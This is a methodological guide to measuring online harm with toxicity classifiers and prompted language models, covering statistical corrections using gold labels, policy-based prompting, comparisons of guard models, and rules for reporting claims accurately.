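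They tested the method on 18 tasks. In 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was in a set of texts, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 gold labels. Three of these tasks are close to the study of harm:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias of the model's rates alone (points) | Typical error with 100 human labels alone (points) | Typical error with both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
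| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech, six categories | 35.9% | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias, even for toxicity, where the model was only slightly better than chance. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 96% of the time in these three tasks, while intervals based on the toxicity model alone never did. The gain in precision over using human labels alone was small. With the correction, 100 human labels gave about the same precision as 135 labels alone for misinformation, and hardly more than 100 for toxicity.

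The remaining task was a regression relating the topics of 10,000 US Congress bills to their sponsors' party, ideology and chamber. In the version where topics were equally common, adding GPT-3's labels reduced the typical error by 14% compared with gold labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3 was given five examples. Today's models would probably save more labels than Flan-UL2 and GPT-3 did, because the gain grows as predictions improve.

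Egami and colleagues designed their method for studies in which harm is the outcome. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer a correction, maximum likelihood adjustment, that also covers studies in which harm is the explanatory variable, such as those asking whether abuse makes politicians post less. It fits the regression together with an error model, which describes how the classifier's label depends on the true label and on other variables.

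Suppose a politician receives a message that the team hasn't labelled. The adjustment includes the message twice, once as abusive and once as harmless, and weights each copy by its probability. In the invented example, a flagged text would count as one-third harmful and two-thirds harmless, and an unflagged text as 2% harmful. More formally, each unlabelled message contributes

*P*(*Y* | *h*, *Z*) × *P*(*C* | *h*, *Y*, *Z*) × *P*(*h* | *Z*), added up over *h* = 0 and *h* = 1.

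Here *h* is the unknown true label, *C* is the classifier's label, *Y* is the outcome (such as whether the politician posts the next day), and *Z* stands for other variables (such as gender). The first factor is the regression the team is interested in, the second is the error model, and the third describes how common abuse is. A computer searches for the values that make all the observed data most probable. For labelled messages, *h* is known, so only one copy is needed.

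The adjustment can handle systematic error because the error model can include *Y* and *Z*, but the team has to specify that model correctly. If the classifier flags harmless messages more often when they are sent to women, and the error model leaves out gender, the estimate will still be biased. Design-based supervised learning doesn't need a correct error model because it relies on the known sampling probabilities.

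TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their maximum likelihood adjustment with three other corrections in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 texts, 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were right about 73% of the time. Only their adjustment approached the true effect in all four scenarios, with random or systematic errors in either the outcome or an explanatory variable. When errors in the outcome were systematic, it needed a large dataset to do much better than human labels alone. Its intervals were also unreliable when harm was the outcome and there were few human labels. The experimental R package *misclassificationmodels* does the calculation.

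### When the coders disagree

All these corrections treat the gold labels as true. If both coders overlook veiled threats, the corrected rate will leave them out too. A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because coders tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with this by having an expert decide a random part of the sample. They add a second correction to the pseudo-label:

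pseudo-label = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*m* − *g*) + (*RV* / *πρ*) × (*A* − *m*).

In this formula, *A* is the expert's decision, and *m* predicts it from the coders' labels and the classifier's score. *V* is 1 if the expert reviewed the text, and *ρ* is the probability that the expert reviews it. The middle term uses the coders' labels to correct the classifier, and the last term uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders.

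They tested this on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, to estimate how personal attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in. A separate panel of crowdworkers supplied the reference labels and stood in for the expert. In each of 200 repetitions, coders labelled about 10% of the comments, and the expert decided the labels for about a quarter of those. The true coefficient was −1.42.

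With the classifier alone, the estimate was off by 0.39. Correcting it with the coders' majority label reduced the error only to 0.33, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Using only the expert's decisions removed the bias, with a typical error of 0.098. Adding the coders' labels reduced the typical error to 0.083. In a simulation with a weak classifier, unreliable coders and few expert decisions, the coders' labels added almost nothing.

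A quarter of 10% of 116,000 is about 2,900, which is far more expert decisions than a small team can manage. But the team can use the same design as a check, with a sample of 500 texts. Chew and Williams recommend sending the expert more of the texts on which the coders disagree, while still including some on which they agree. Suppose the coders disagree on 50 texts, and the expert decides all of these plus a random 45 of the other 450. If the expert overturns two of the 45, each represents ten texts, so the coders may have made the same mistake on about 20 of the 450. If they had called all 20 harmless, the estimated rate of harmful content would rise by four percentage points. An estimate based on two texts is very uncertain, but it gives the team a reason to revise the codebook.

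Labelling each text several times also means labelling fewer texts. In simulations for *"You" Is Not Toxic*, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one rater per text as with fixed labels, and 1.16 times as wide when three raters decided each label by majority. Starting with three raters and adding two more if they disagreed reduced the ratio to 1.07, with an average of 3.6 raters per text.

Spreading a fixed number of ratings over more texts still gives a more precise estimate. Since intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, 3,000 texts with one rating each would give an interval about a quarter narrower than 1,000 texts with three. But single ratings measure how often a random rater finds a text toxic, which is slightly different from how many texts most raters find toxic. The team also can't use them to see where its codebook is unclear.

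### Rare harms

When harm is rare, coders labelling a random sample spend most of their time on harmless texts. The team can use the classifier to choose a better sample, as long as it records each text's probability of selection. In the invented example, the team could label 150 of the 12,000 flagged texts and 350 of the 88,000 unflagged ones. Each labelled text then represents 80 texts if it was flagged and about 251 if it was not. The standard error falls to about 0.84 points, so the 500 labels give as precise an estimate as about 800 random ones. When the team used the same classifier only after drawing a random sample, the 500 labels were as precise as 610.

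Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately helps less if the classifier misses much of the harm. Suppose only 500 of the 100,000 texts (0.5%) are harmful. A random sample of 500 would contain two or three of them on average, and about one such sample in twelve would contain none. The team instead labels 200 of the 2,000 flagged texts and 300 of the 98,000 unflagged ones. Each unflagged text in the sample represents about 327 in the collection, so finding one more or one fewer harmful text among those 300 changes the estimated rate by about 0.33 percentage points, when the true rate is only 0.5%. Even if the coders find no harmful texts among the 300, up to 1% of the unflagged texts could plausibly be harmful, which is 980 texts, or nearly twice the true total.

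For harm this rare, a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would require labelling about 5,000 randomly chosen items. A small team may have to settle for an upper limit, or report only how much harm the classifier finds and say that the amount it misses is unknown.

The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow when a result depends on a few harmful texts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* tested this in simulations on fully labelled datasets. With 250 randomly sampled labels, the 95% intervals of a weighted difference estimator contained the true value in as few as 55% of repetitions. The worst cases were mostly estimates of the link between a thread's length and its toxicity, which depends heavily on the few comments in short threads. Sampling more of the comments that mattered most to the result, and whose labels were hardest to predict, raised this to at least 92%. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels,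 this sampling method also gave intervals about a quarter narrower than those of design-based supervised learning with a random sample.

### Training a small model on the labels

The team could also use its gold labels to train a classifier that follows its own definition. In Gajewska's study of misogyny, two small language networks reached F1 scores of about 0.75 after training on fewer than 700 comments. But almost half the comments in that dataset were harmful. A random sample of 500 texts with a harm rate of 6% would give a classifier only 30 harmful examples to learn from.

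It takes fewer resources to keep the off-the-shelf classifier and use the gold labels to adjust its scores. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) call this step recalibration and build it into prediction-powered inference. They show that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one based on human labels alone, even if the recalibration is poor.

A new model will also make mistakes, so its rates need correcting too. The team can't simply reuse the training labels for this correction, because if the model overfits, the gap between human and model labels will look too small on its training texts. The team can either set some labels aside for the correction or use cross-fitting, which allows every label to be used for both training and correction.

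Two studies of simulated human answers examined how to divide human labels between training a model and correcting its estimates. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the best results with 1,000 human responses came from using 60% to 80% of them for correction and the rest for training. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, needed 48% to 54% fewer labels to estimate average wine ratings than with human ratings alone. With very few labels, improving the prompt worked better than training.

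Ye and colleagues also trained the model to make its errors as uniform as possible, whereas ordinary training penalises every error. The correction removes any constant error, so a model that always rates wines two points too high is as useful as a perfect one. This training reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. The result comes from wine ratings, and the reduction may be smaller for a model of rare harms. But the same principle applies to choosing a harm classifier. Once a team has gold labels, a classifier that overstates harm by the same amount everywhere is more useful than one that is right on average but makes unpredictable mistakes.

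## Is it better to write the study's definition into a prompt?

Instead of adapting a classifier's scores, a team can write the study's definition into a prompt with one text and ask a language model to label the text by that definition. The model can be general-purpose, such as GPT or Gemini, or a guard model that accepts a policy as input. Prompting this way usually fits a study better than using a classifier's default definition, if the study's definition is detailed and the model follows it.

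Asking a language model about toxicity without defining it helps less. In 2023, *Critical Perspectives* compared Perspective with GPT-3 prompted with a few labelled examples. On 250 sentences, most of them written to get low Perspective scores, GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.61 and Perspective 0.08. On 1,000 tweets from a standard hate speech dataset, GPT-3 scored 0.52 and Perspective 0.48. GPT-3 also flagged 83% of the harmless sentences that contained swear words. Models have improved greatly since then, but a prompt that only mentions toxicity still leaves the definition to the model.

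### From one sentence to a policy

Suppose again that a team studies polite but dehumanising language about migrants. If its prompt only asks whether a post dehumanises migrants, the model has to decide whether slurs count, and whether a post counts if it quotes a dehumanising remark to condemn it. The team can settle such points in a policy:

| Part of the policy | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | The post describes migrants as less than human. |
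| Required elements | The post refers to migrants, refugees or asylum seekers, and it likens them to animals, a disease, dirt or a natural disaster. Both elements must be present. |
| Inclusions | Polite, joking and supposedly scientific comparisons count. |
| Exclusions | Slurs and insults without such a comparison do not count. Neither does criticism of immigration policy, or a post that quotes a comparison to object to it. |
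| Borderline example, harmful | "As with any invasive species, migrants call for sensible population management." |
| Borderline example, harmless | "A flood of asylum applications has overwhelmed the office." (The flood consists of applications, not people.) |

Real policies grow in the same way. The social media platform Bluesky has a "rude" label for crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts this definition into a prompt and adds two exceptions, one for harsh criticism that has substance and one for crude language about a situation or an object instead of a person.

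Some policies are far longer. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes policies, called constitutions, that Berlin and Swanda wrote at the technology company Cisco. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. It counts a conversation as harassment only if all three of these are present: a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse. A request for a convincing bomb threat with no identifiable victim therefore falls outside the category. The constitution also specifies how cautious the model should be when in doubt and includes a ruling on every disputed case that Cisco has investigated.

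Berlin and Swanda look for gaps in a constitution by running models from different companies on the same conversations. They trace each disagreement between the models to an unclear rule, rewrite the rule and run the models again. A small team can do this with two models and a few hundred texts. As when testing a codebook, the team should keep those texts out of its final gold-labelled sample.

### When does the definition change the labels?

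Berlin and Swanda also tested how much the choice of definition matters. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots, under six definitions each of hate speech, harassment and non-violent crime. Four of the definitions came from published taxonomies, including OpenAI's and Llama Guard 3's, and the other two were Cisco's own paragraph and its constitution.

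The choice of definition hardly mattered for hate speech. Any two of the six definitions led to different labels for at most 20 conversations per 1,000. All six concern attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, so they differ little. HarmBench also has no hate speech category, so there was probably not much hate speech on which the labels could differ.

For non-violent crime, the labels differed for 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. The category can include anything from making drugs to hacking, and a one-paragraph definition doesn't settle which acts count. About 100 of the 392 conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted film for free, so a single decision about piracy could change about a quarter of those labels. Harassment fell in between, and its definitions differed on defamation of politicians and abuse within role-play.

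To check whether the two definitions produce different labels, a team can prompt one model to label a few hundred texts twice, once under the study's definition and once under the classifier's published definition. Since the model and the texts stay the same, differences between the two sets of labels come mainly from the definitions. If the labels rarely differ, any poor results from the classifier probably have another cause, such as inaccuracy or training labels that depart from the published definition.

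Detailed definitions also made different models agree more often. Berlin and Swanda tested this on real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset and weighted the results to reflect how rare harm is in ordinary use. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | Disagreements per 1,000 conversations, paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000 conversations, constitution |
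|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The largest improvement was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, for harassment as judged by Opus and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Part of this may simply be because two models that flag almost nothing will seldom disagree. The harassment constitution limits flags to unambiguous cases, and as few as 16 of the roughly 1,200 sampled conversations counted as harassment under it.

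Different models' labels can also agree when the definition leaves out what the study is about. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that human annotators considered harassment, mostly requests for defamatory claims about named politicians. After Berlin and Swanda revised the rules, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but the labels still missed 48% of the harassment conversations.

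### Bluesky's policy in a prompt

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models can follow a platform's policy on real posts. They collected four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts, many with images:

- a random sample of all posts
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, for example as rude, threatening or pornographic
- posts that resembled these but had no label
- posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, which were likely to be harmless.

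Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. Only about two dozen of the random posts were harmful.

The models received the policy in up to three parts: the label definitions (242 words), the platform's principles (about 1,600 words) and detailed rules for applying the labels (about 1,200 words). With only the definitions, they flagged far too many random posts. The detailed rules helped most, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%.

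| System | Policy | Sensitivity, random posts | Share of flags that were correct, random posts | F1, random posts | Sensitivity, posts Bluesky had labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's | 42% | 9% | 0.14 | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 50% | 16% | 0.24 | 61% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 83% | 30% | 0.44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Bluesky's | 58% | 31% | 0.41 | 98% |
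| Gemma 4 (31B) | Bluesky's | 67% | 42% | 0.52 | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Bluesky's | 67% | 55% | 0.60 | 97% |
| Bluesky's moderation service | Bluesky's | 12% | 100% | 0.22 | 100% by design |

Llama Guard 4 did better with Bluesky's policy than with Meta's, largely because it flagged fewer harmless posts. But it still missed kinds of harm that Bluesky's policy covers. It often labelled targeted insults and profanity as safe, although they fall under Bluesky's "rude" label, and it passed some nudity as not explicit enough. Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta used to make Llama Guard 4, flagged many of the posts that Llama Guard 4 missed.

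Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed taxonomy makes a model hard to steer with a prompt. Llama 4 Scout is also much larger than Llama Guard, so the training may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a team can't assume that Llama Guard will apply a new definition just because its prompt can include one.

The random sample has so few harmful posts that a single one changes sensitivity by about four percentage points, which makes the smaller differences between models unreliable. The gap between Llama Guard and Llama 4 Scout is more reliable because it also appears among the posts Bluesky had labelled.

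The researchers also tried replacing the principles and detailed rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. With ten typical examples per label, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy, but labelling cost 2.7 times as much. Using the labelled posts most similar to the one under review worked worse, with a false positive rate on random posts of 28.7% across ten models, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. One likely reason is that the harmless examples all came from organisations' accounts. For a joke full of swearing, the prompt would have included rude posts that resembled it, but only news items as harmless examples. A policy's borderline examples should therefore include harmless texts that look harmful.

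### Models built to follow a policy

Some newer guard models are designed to apply policies their makers have never seen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and reasons about it before answering. Shieldstral, a small model from the French company Mistral, takes general instructions, a yes-or-no question and a text, and scores the text by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". CourtGuard is a procedure that works with various models. It retrieves relevant passages from a policy, has one model argue that a text breaks the rules and another that it does not, and has a third decide.

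*CourtGuard* reports a test on 100 Wikipedia edits, half of them vandalism, with Wikipedia's vandalism rules as the policy. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each judged 90 edits correctly, and the ordinary gpt-oss-20b judged 86 correctly. A difference of four edits could be chance. The models' training data also very likely included Wikipedia's rules, so the policy was probably not new to them. The test therefore gives little indication of how they would handle a definition that departs from the usual meaning of a word.

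In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a harder test. A language model wrote pairs of harmful texts from neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. The guard had to flag only the text that matched the question, so a guard that only recognised harm would fail. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 94.1%, and Shieldstral, which has about a seventh as many parameters, had 91.3%. Shieldstral needed training on similar artificial pairs to reach that level. A version trained only on public safety datasets scored 61.1% on a related set.

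Shieldstral did much worse on real posts. In the Bluesky study, it caught 96% of the harmful random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. It answered ten questions about each post, one per label, and one "yes" flagged the post. False alarms add up across questions as they do across merged categories, so a false positive rate of about 4% per question could produce this result. This problem couldn't show up in the artificial test, which contained no ordinary harmless posts. A team that uses Shieldstral should ask as few questions as its definition allows and choose the threshold on its own texts.

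In Berlin and Swanda's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b applied the constitutions about as consistently as far larger models. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small general model, was less consistent. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, it flagged too much, because it reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions. A long policy is therefore useful only with a model that can apply all of it.

### Using Perspective and a prompted definition together

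*Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025) used both kinds of measure to study whether offensive tweets benefit members of the US Congress. The main measure was Perspective's toxicity score for about three million tweets from 2017 to 2022. The second was a label from the language model DeepSeek-V3, whose prompt defined toxicity as "disrespectful or aggressive language breaking norms of civil political debate". The prompt listed insults, degrading comments and vilification as toxic. It excluded strong but respectful criticism, profanity that demeans nobody, and offensive quotations that the politician does not endorse.

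Motte added the second measure for three reasons. Perspective's definition is broad, and its scores may not separate incivility from criticism or anger. The definition also describes comments that make people leave a discussion, which fits poorly with a study of whether toxic tweets attract attention. Perspective's advantage is its continuous score, which Motte used to find days when a politician was unusually toxic.

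To check the measures, two research assistants labelled 300 tweets, a third of which had high Perspective scores. Motte ran the same prompt on five models. Their F1 scores, averaged over toxic and non-toxic tweets, ranged from 0.70 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.90 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.87 and was the best overall on the study's seven labelling tasks. These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance because they exclude tweets on which the assistants disagreed. Across all 300 tweets, DeepSeek agreed with one assistant 92% of the time and with the other 89%, and the assistants agreed with each other 89% of the time.

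Toxic tweets received about 17% more likes than other tweets by the same politician in the same week. In the week after an unusually toxic day, the share of voters who intended to vote for the politician rose by 2.4 percentage points. Motte reports that the results hold with either measure, so they don't seem to depend on Jigsaw's definition. But both measures could share errors, such as missing the same veiled insults.

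Cost limited the second measure to 753,806 tweets, all by House members who ran for re-election in 2020. A team with less money could prompt a model on a random sample of its texts and keep Perspective, or its replacement, for the rest. If the two measures lead to different findings, a good first step is to read the texts that they rate differently.

### What a prompt leaves unsolved

Even with a detailed policy, a model's labels depend partly on its own idea of harm. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the same rules and a post saying that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe under the rule that protects political opinion. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in each such disagreement, and their agreement with each other was only fair (kappa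 = 0.27). Berlin and Swanda found that many of the disagreements remaining under their constitutions depended on how readily a model treated the user as suspicious. A team whose results depend on such cases should either add a rule for them or report the results under both readings.

Small changes in a prompt can also change the results. The team should therefore finalize the model, the prompt and the rule for unclear answers before it compares any groups, as it should with hand-picked weights.

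Some models refuse to label the most harmful texts. When Majumdar and colleagues included example posts in their prompts, Google's filters blocked Gemini's answers for 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, most often sexual ones. GPT-5.6 refused none. The blocked posts contained images, so refusals may be rarer in a study of text alone. But a team that drops refused texts removes mostly harmful ones and underestimates the rate of harm. The team should instead count refusals separately and label those texts by hand.

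Companies can also change or withdraw the models they host, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. A team can avoid this by saving a copy of an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard. Even then, the labels may not be identical each time. Berlin and Swanda note that the same model can judge a borderline conversation differently from one run to the next. The team can estimate how often this happens by labelling a few hundred texts twice.

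Prompting costs more than Perspective, which is free. Labelling the 4,000 Bluesky posts with a written policy cost $17 to $63 per run, depending on the model and the policy's length. At that rate, 100,000 posts would cost roughly $400 to $1,600, though posts without images should be cheaper. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy on one high-end graphics processor, so 100,000 posts would take around 34 hours. CourtGuard is slower because it runs a debate between models for each text.

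A prompted model needs gold labels as much as any other classifier. About 2.4% of the random Bluesky posts were harmful. With the same policy, Gemini's estimate would have been about 2.9%, GPT-5.6's 4.5% and Llama 4 Scout's 6.7%. Gemini's estimate is close partly because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, which may not happen on another collection. A team can check whether they do with a random sample of gold labels, and use the same sample to correct the model's estimate.

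The coders have to apply the same policy as the model, which is difficult if the policy is very long. Berlin and Swanda gave the constitution for non-violent crime to human annotators and to language models. Three annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and three models disagreed on 84. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but three of four annotators did not flag the request to download a film. If coders forget rules that the model applies, the model's correct labels will look like errors. A small team should therefore write a policy short enough for its coders to remember, and use the same document as the codebook and the prompt.

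## What may a study claim, and what must it report?

A team that can't correct its classifier's errors or replace the classifier can still publish a sound study if it claims no more than the classifier measured. Many papers claim more, often in the title.

### How researchers describe their scores

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review is the broadest review of how researchers use Perspective. They searched three academic databases, found 768 records, removed duplicates and irrelevant results, and obtained the full text of 397 papers. One researcher read the passages around every mention of Perspective and decided whether the paper used the tool and for what. This yielded 229 papers, and following citations from public datasets added 12 more. As a check, a language model classified the same 397 papers. It agreed with the researcher on 97% of decisions about inclusion but only 80% of decisions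 about type of use. The researcher reconsidered every disagreement and changed three of the decisions about type.

Of the 241 papers, 140 relied on Perspective's scores to evaluate language models, study online discourse or filter training data. Some of these measure toxicity and call it toxicity, some use the scores as a proxy for another harm and acknowledge the gap, and others use them as a proxy without mentioning the gap. Hartmann and colleagues consider the unstated gap the most serious problem, but they did not count the papers in each group, so the review does not show how common it is. The review is also far from complete. Nogara and colleagues found more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mentioned Perspective API by January 2024, although many may mention it only in passing.

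### Three ways to claim too much

A study can err by treating findings about the construct its classifier measures as findings about a different one. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Mihaljević and Steffen, who found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. A team that finds low toxicity scores on a forum therefore can't conclude that the forum has little antisemitism.

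A study can also extend its findings to texts on which nobody has tested the classifier. Gehman and colleagues applied Perspective to language model output, but they supported its use with an AUC of 0.97 on comments from Wikipedia and news sites (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one). *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of how to provoke chatbots into toxic replies, checked Perspective against the majority vote of three of its researchers. Only 53% of Perspective's flags were correct, and its F1 was 0.58. These figures aren't directly comparable with an AUC, but they show that a good result on news comments did not guarantee a good one on chatbots. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the general rule that researchers must demonstrate validity for the particular claim and use, and not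 infer it from predictive performance alone.

Even good agreement with human labels may be weak evidence that a classifier measures toxicity well. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same Jigsaw annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Agreement with such a benchmark shows that Perspective's scores match Jigsaw's scheme, but the scheme may still be a poor account of toxicity.

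A study makes its largest leap when it goes from scoring text to claiming that people were harmed. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a toxicity score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Even if the scores were that well calibrated, those ten people would be hypothetical raters, not the comment's readers or targets. A person can also find a comment toxic without being hurt by it or leaving the discussion because of it.

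Counts of toxic posts don't measure exposure either. Suppose one forum has 100 toxic posts that ten people each read, and another has ten toxic posts that 5,000 people each read. The first forum has ten times as many toxic posts, but its toxic posts are read 1,000 times in total, while those on the second are read 50,000 times. A study of harm to people needs data about people, such as views, survey answers or whether the targets of abuse stopped posting.

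### Rewriting an overclaim

In an invented example, two regional newspapers start allowing anonymous comments. A team uses Perspective to score 40,000 comments from the three months before the change and 40,000 from the three months after. The share scoring at least 0.7 for toxicity rises from 4% to 6%.

The team's draft title is "Anonymity fuels online hate and silences minorities". The main sentence of the abstract is "Anonymous posting increased hate speech on the internet by 50%, driving minorities out of public debate." The team corrects the sentence one step at a time:

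| Correction | Sentence after the correction |
|---|---|
| Name the construct that the classifier measures | Anonymous posting increased toxicity on the internet by 50%, driving minorities out of public debate. |
| Name the texts | Anonymous posting increased toxicity in two regional newspapers' comments by 50%, driving minorities out of the debate there. |
| Remove harm that nobody measured | Anonymous posting increased toxicity in two regional newspapers' comments by 50%. |
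| Remove the untested cause | Toxicity in two regional newspapers' comments was 50% higher in the three months after they allowed anonymous posting. |
| Report the measurement | The share of comments that Perspective scored at least 0.7 for toxicity rose from 4% to 6% in the three months after two regional newspapers allowed anonymous posting. |

The claim about cause needs correcting whichever classifier the team uses. Something else, such as the news, may have changed at the same time, and the team has no comparison with newspapers that kept their old rules.

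The last correction matters because even "toxicity rose" may be wrong. Anonymous commenters might swear more without being more hostile, which would raise the classifier's false positive rate. The team knows only that more comments scored above the threshold. The new wording also gives both percentages, so readers can see that the 50% increase is a rise of two percentage points.

The title should also name what the study measured, because many people will read only the title. "Perspective toxicity scores before and after two newspapers allowed anonymous comments" is duller than a title about "hate", but it is accurate. Explaining in the methods section that "hate" means a toxicity score would not be enough if the word stayed in the title.

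To write about hate speech, the team needs gold labels. Suppose its coders read 500 random comments from each period and find hate speech in 6 from before the change and 8 from after. The estimated rise is 0.4 percentage points (95% interval about −1.1 to +1.9). The abstract can then add: "Human coders found hate speech in 6 of 500 comments before the change and 8 of 500 after it, too few to tell whether it became more common."

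### What to report

Researchers often leave out what readers need to judge a measurement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of AI evaluation practice, also finds agreement that reporting is weak.

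Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skipped. For a study that reuses a harm classifier, the checklist can fit on one page:

| Item | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| The target definition and the built-in definition, side by side | Readers can see which harms only one of them covers. |
| The attribute or category, and any formula that combines several | A "Perspective score" could be for toxicity, insult, threat or something else. |
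| The threshold, and whether a text exactly at the threshold counts | A different threshold can multiply the measured rate. |
| The model version, and for a prompted model the full prompt and settings | Two versions with the same name can have different definitions. |
| The date of every query | If the provider publishes no version numbers, the date is the best clue to which model produced the score. |
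| The length of the texts, and how the team split or joined them | The classifier may have scored only the beginning. |
| Agreement with gold labels for each group, period or system compared | A good average can hide errors that create a false difference. |
| The main results under a second measure | Readers can see whether the finding depends on one definition of harm. |

Small details of a threshold are easy to get wrong. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed that Gehman and colleagues' paper defines a text as toxic at a score of 0.5 or more, while their code requires a score above 0.5. The difference rarely matters when scores have many decimal places, but it could when a tool rounds them.

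Text length matters most when a team joins texts together. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* aggregates each user's text to get one toxicity value per user. If a team does this by joining the posts before scoring them, the value may reflect only a user's first two or three posts because of Perspective's 501-character limit.

The team should publish four counts for each group in the gold-labelled data: correct flags, false alarms, misses and harmless texts that the classifier didn't flag. Readers can calculate sensitivity, precision or F1 from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from an F1 score.

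A second measure is useful only if it could have disagreed with the first. *Why So Toxic?* reports that Perspective agreed with a classifier called ToxicBert on 96.1% of decisions, and with another, DSC, on 78.9%. High agreement alone is weak evidence, because two classifiers that each flag 5% of texts agree on at least 90% even if they never flag the same one. ToxicBert is also presumably the Detoxify model of that name, which was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it would share many of Perspective's errors. The weaker agreement with DSC was more informative, and the researchers responded sensibly by also reporting results with DSC.

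### Why the query date matters

Jigsaw announced only some of its updates to Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the results with scores from before September 2020. They reported 49% fewer toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a 46% drop.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one containing "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose sharply for several prompts with unusual spellings of swear words. But even when a classifier improves, its new scores can't be compared with older ones.

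Language models' scores fell too. Gehman and colleagues had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 for GPT-3 on toxic prompts. This measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over the prompts. Pozzobon's summary of the research (2023) gives 0.62 for the same continuations after rescoring. A developer who compared a new model's fresh score with GPT-3's published one would have credited the new model with an improvement of up to 0.13 that came from changes in Perspective.

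UDDIA is a method for making language models less toxic. Its developers compared it with older methods using scores copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs a few months after UDDIA's publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than in the original comparison.

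The team rescored HELM's 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of outputs that Perspective classified as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, where first place is the least toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places because other models' scores improved, although its score stayed at 0.101.

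Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the date they scored their texts and, where possible, the texts, and to rescore earlier texts before comparing results. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers rescore each time. If the control set's scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model or, if they can't, mark its results as outdated.

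### What the score archive preserves

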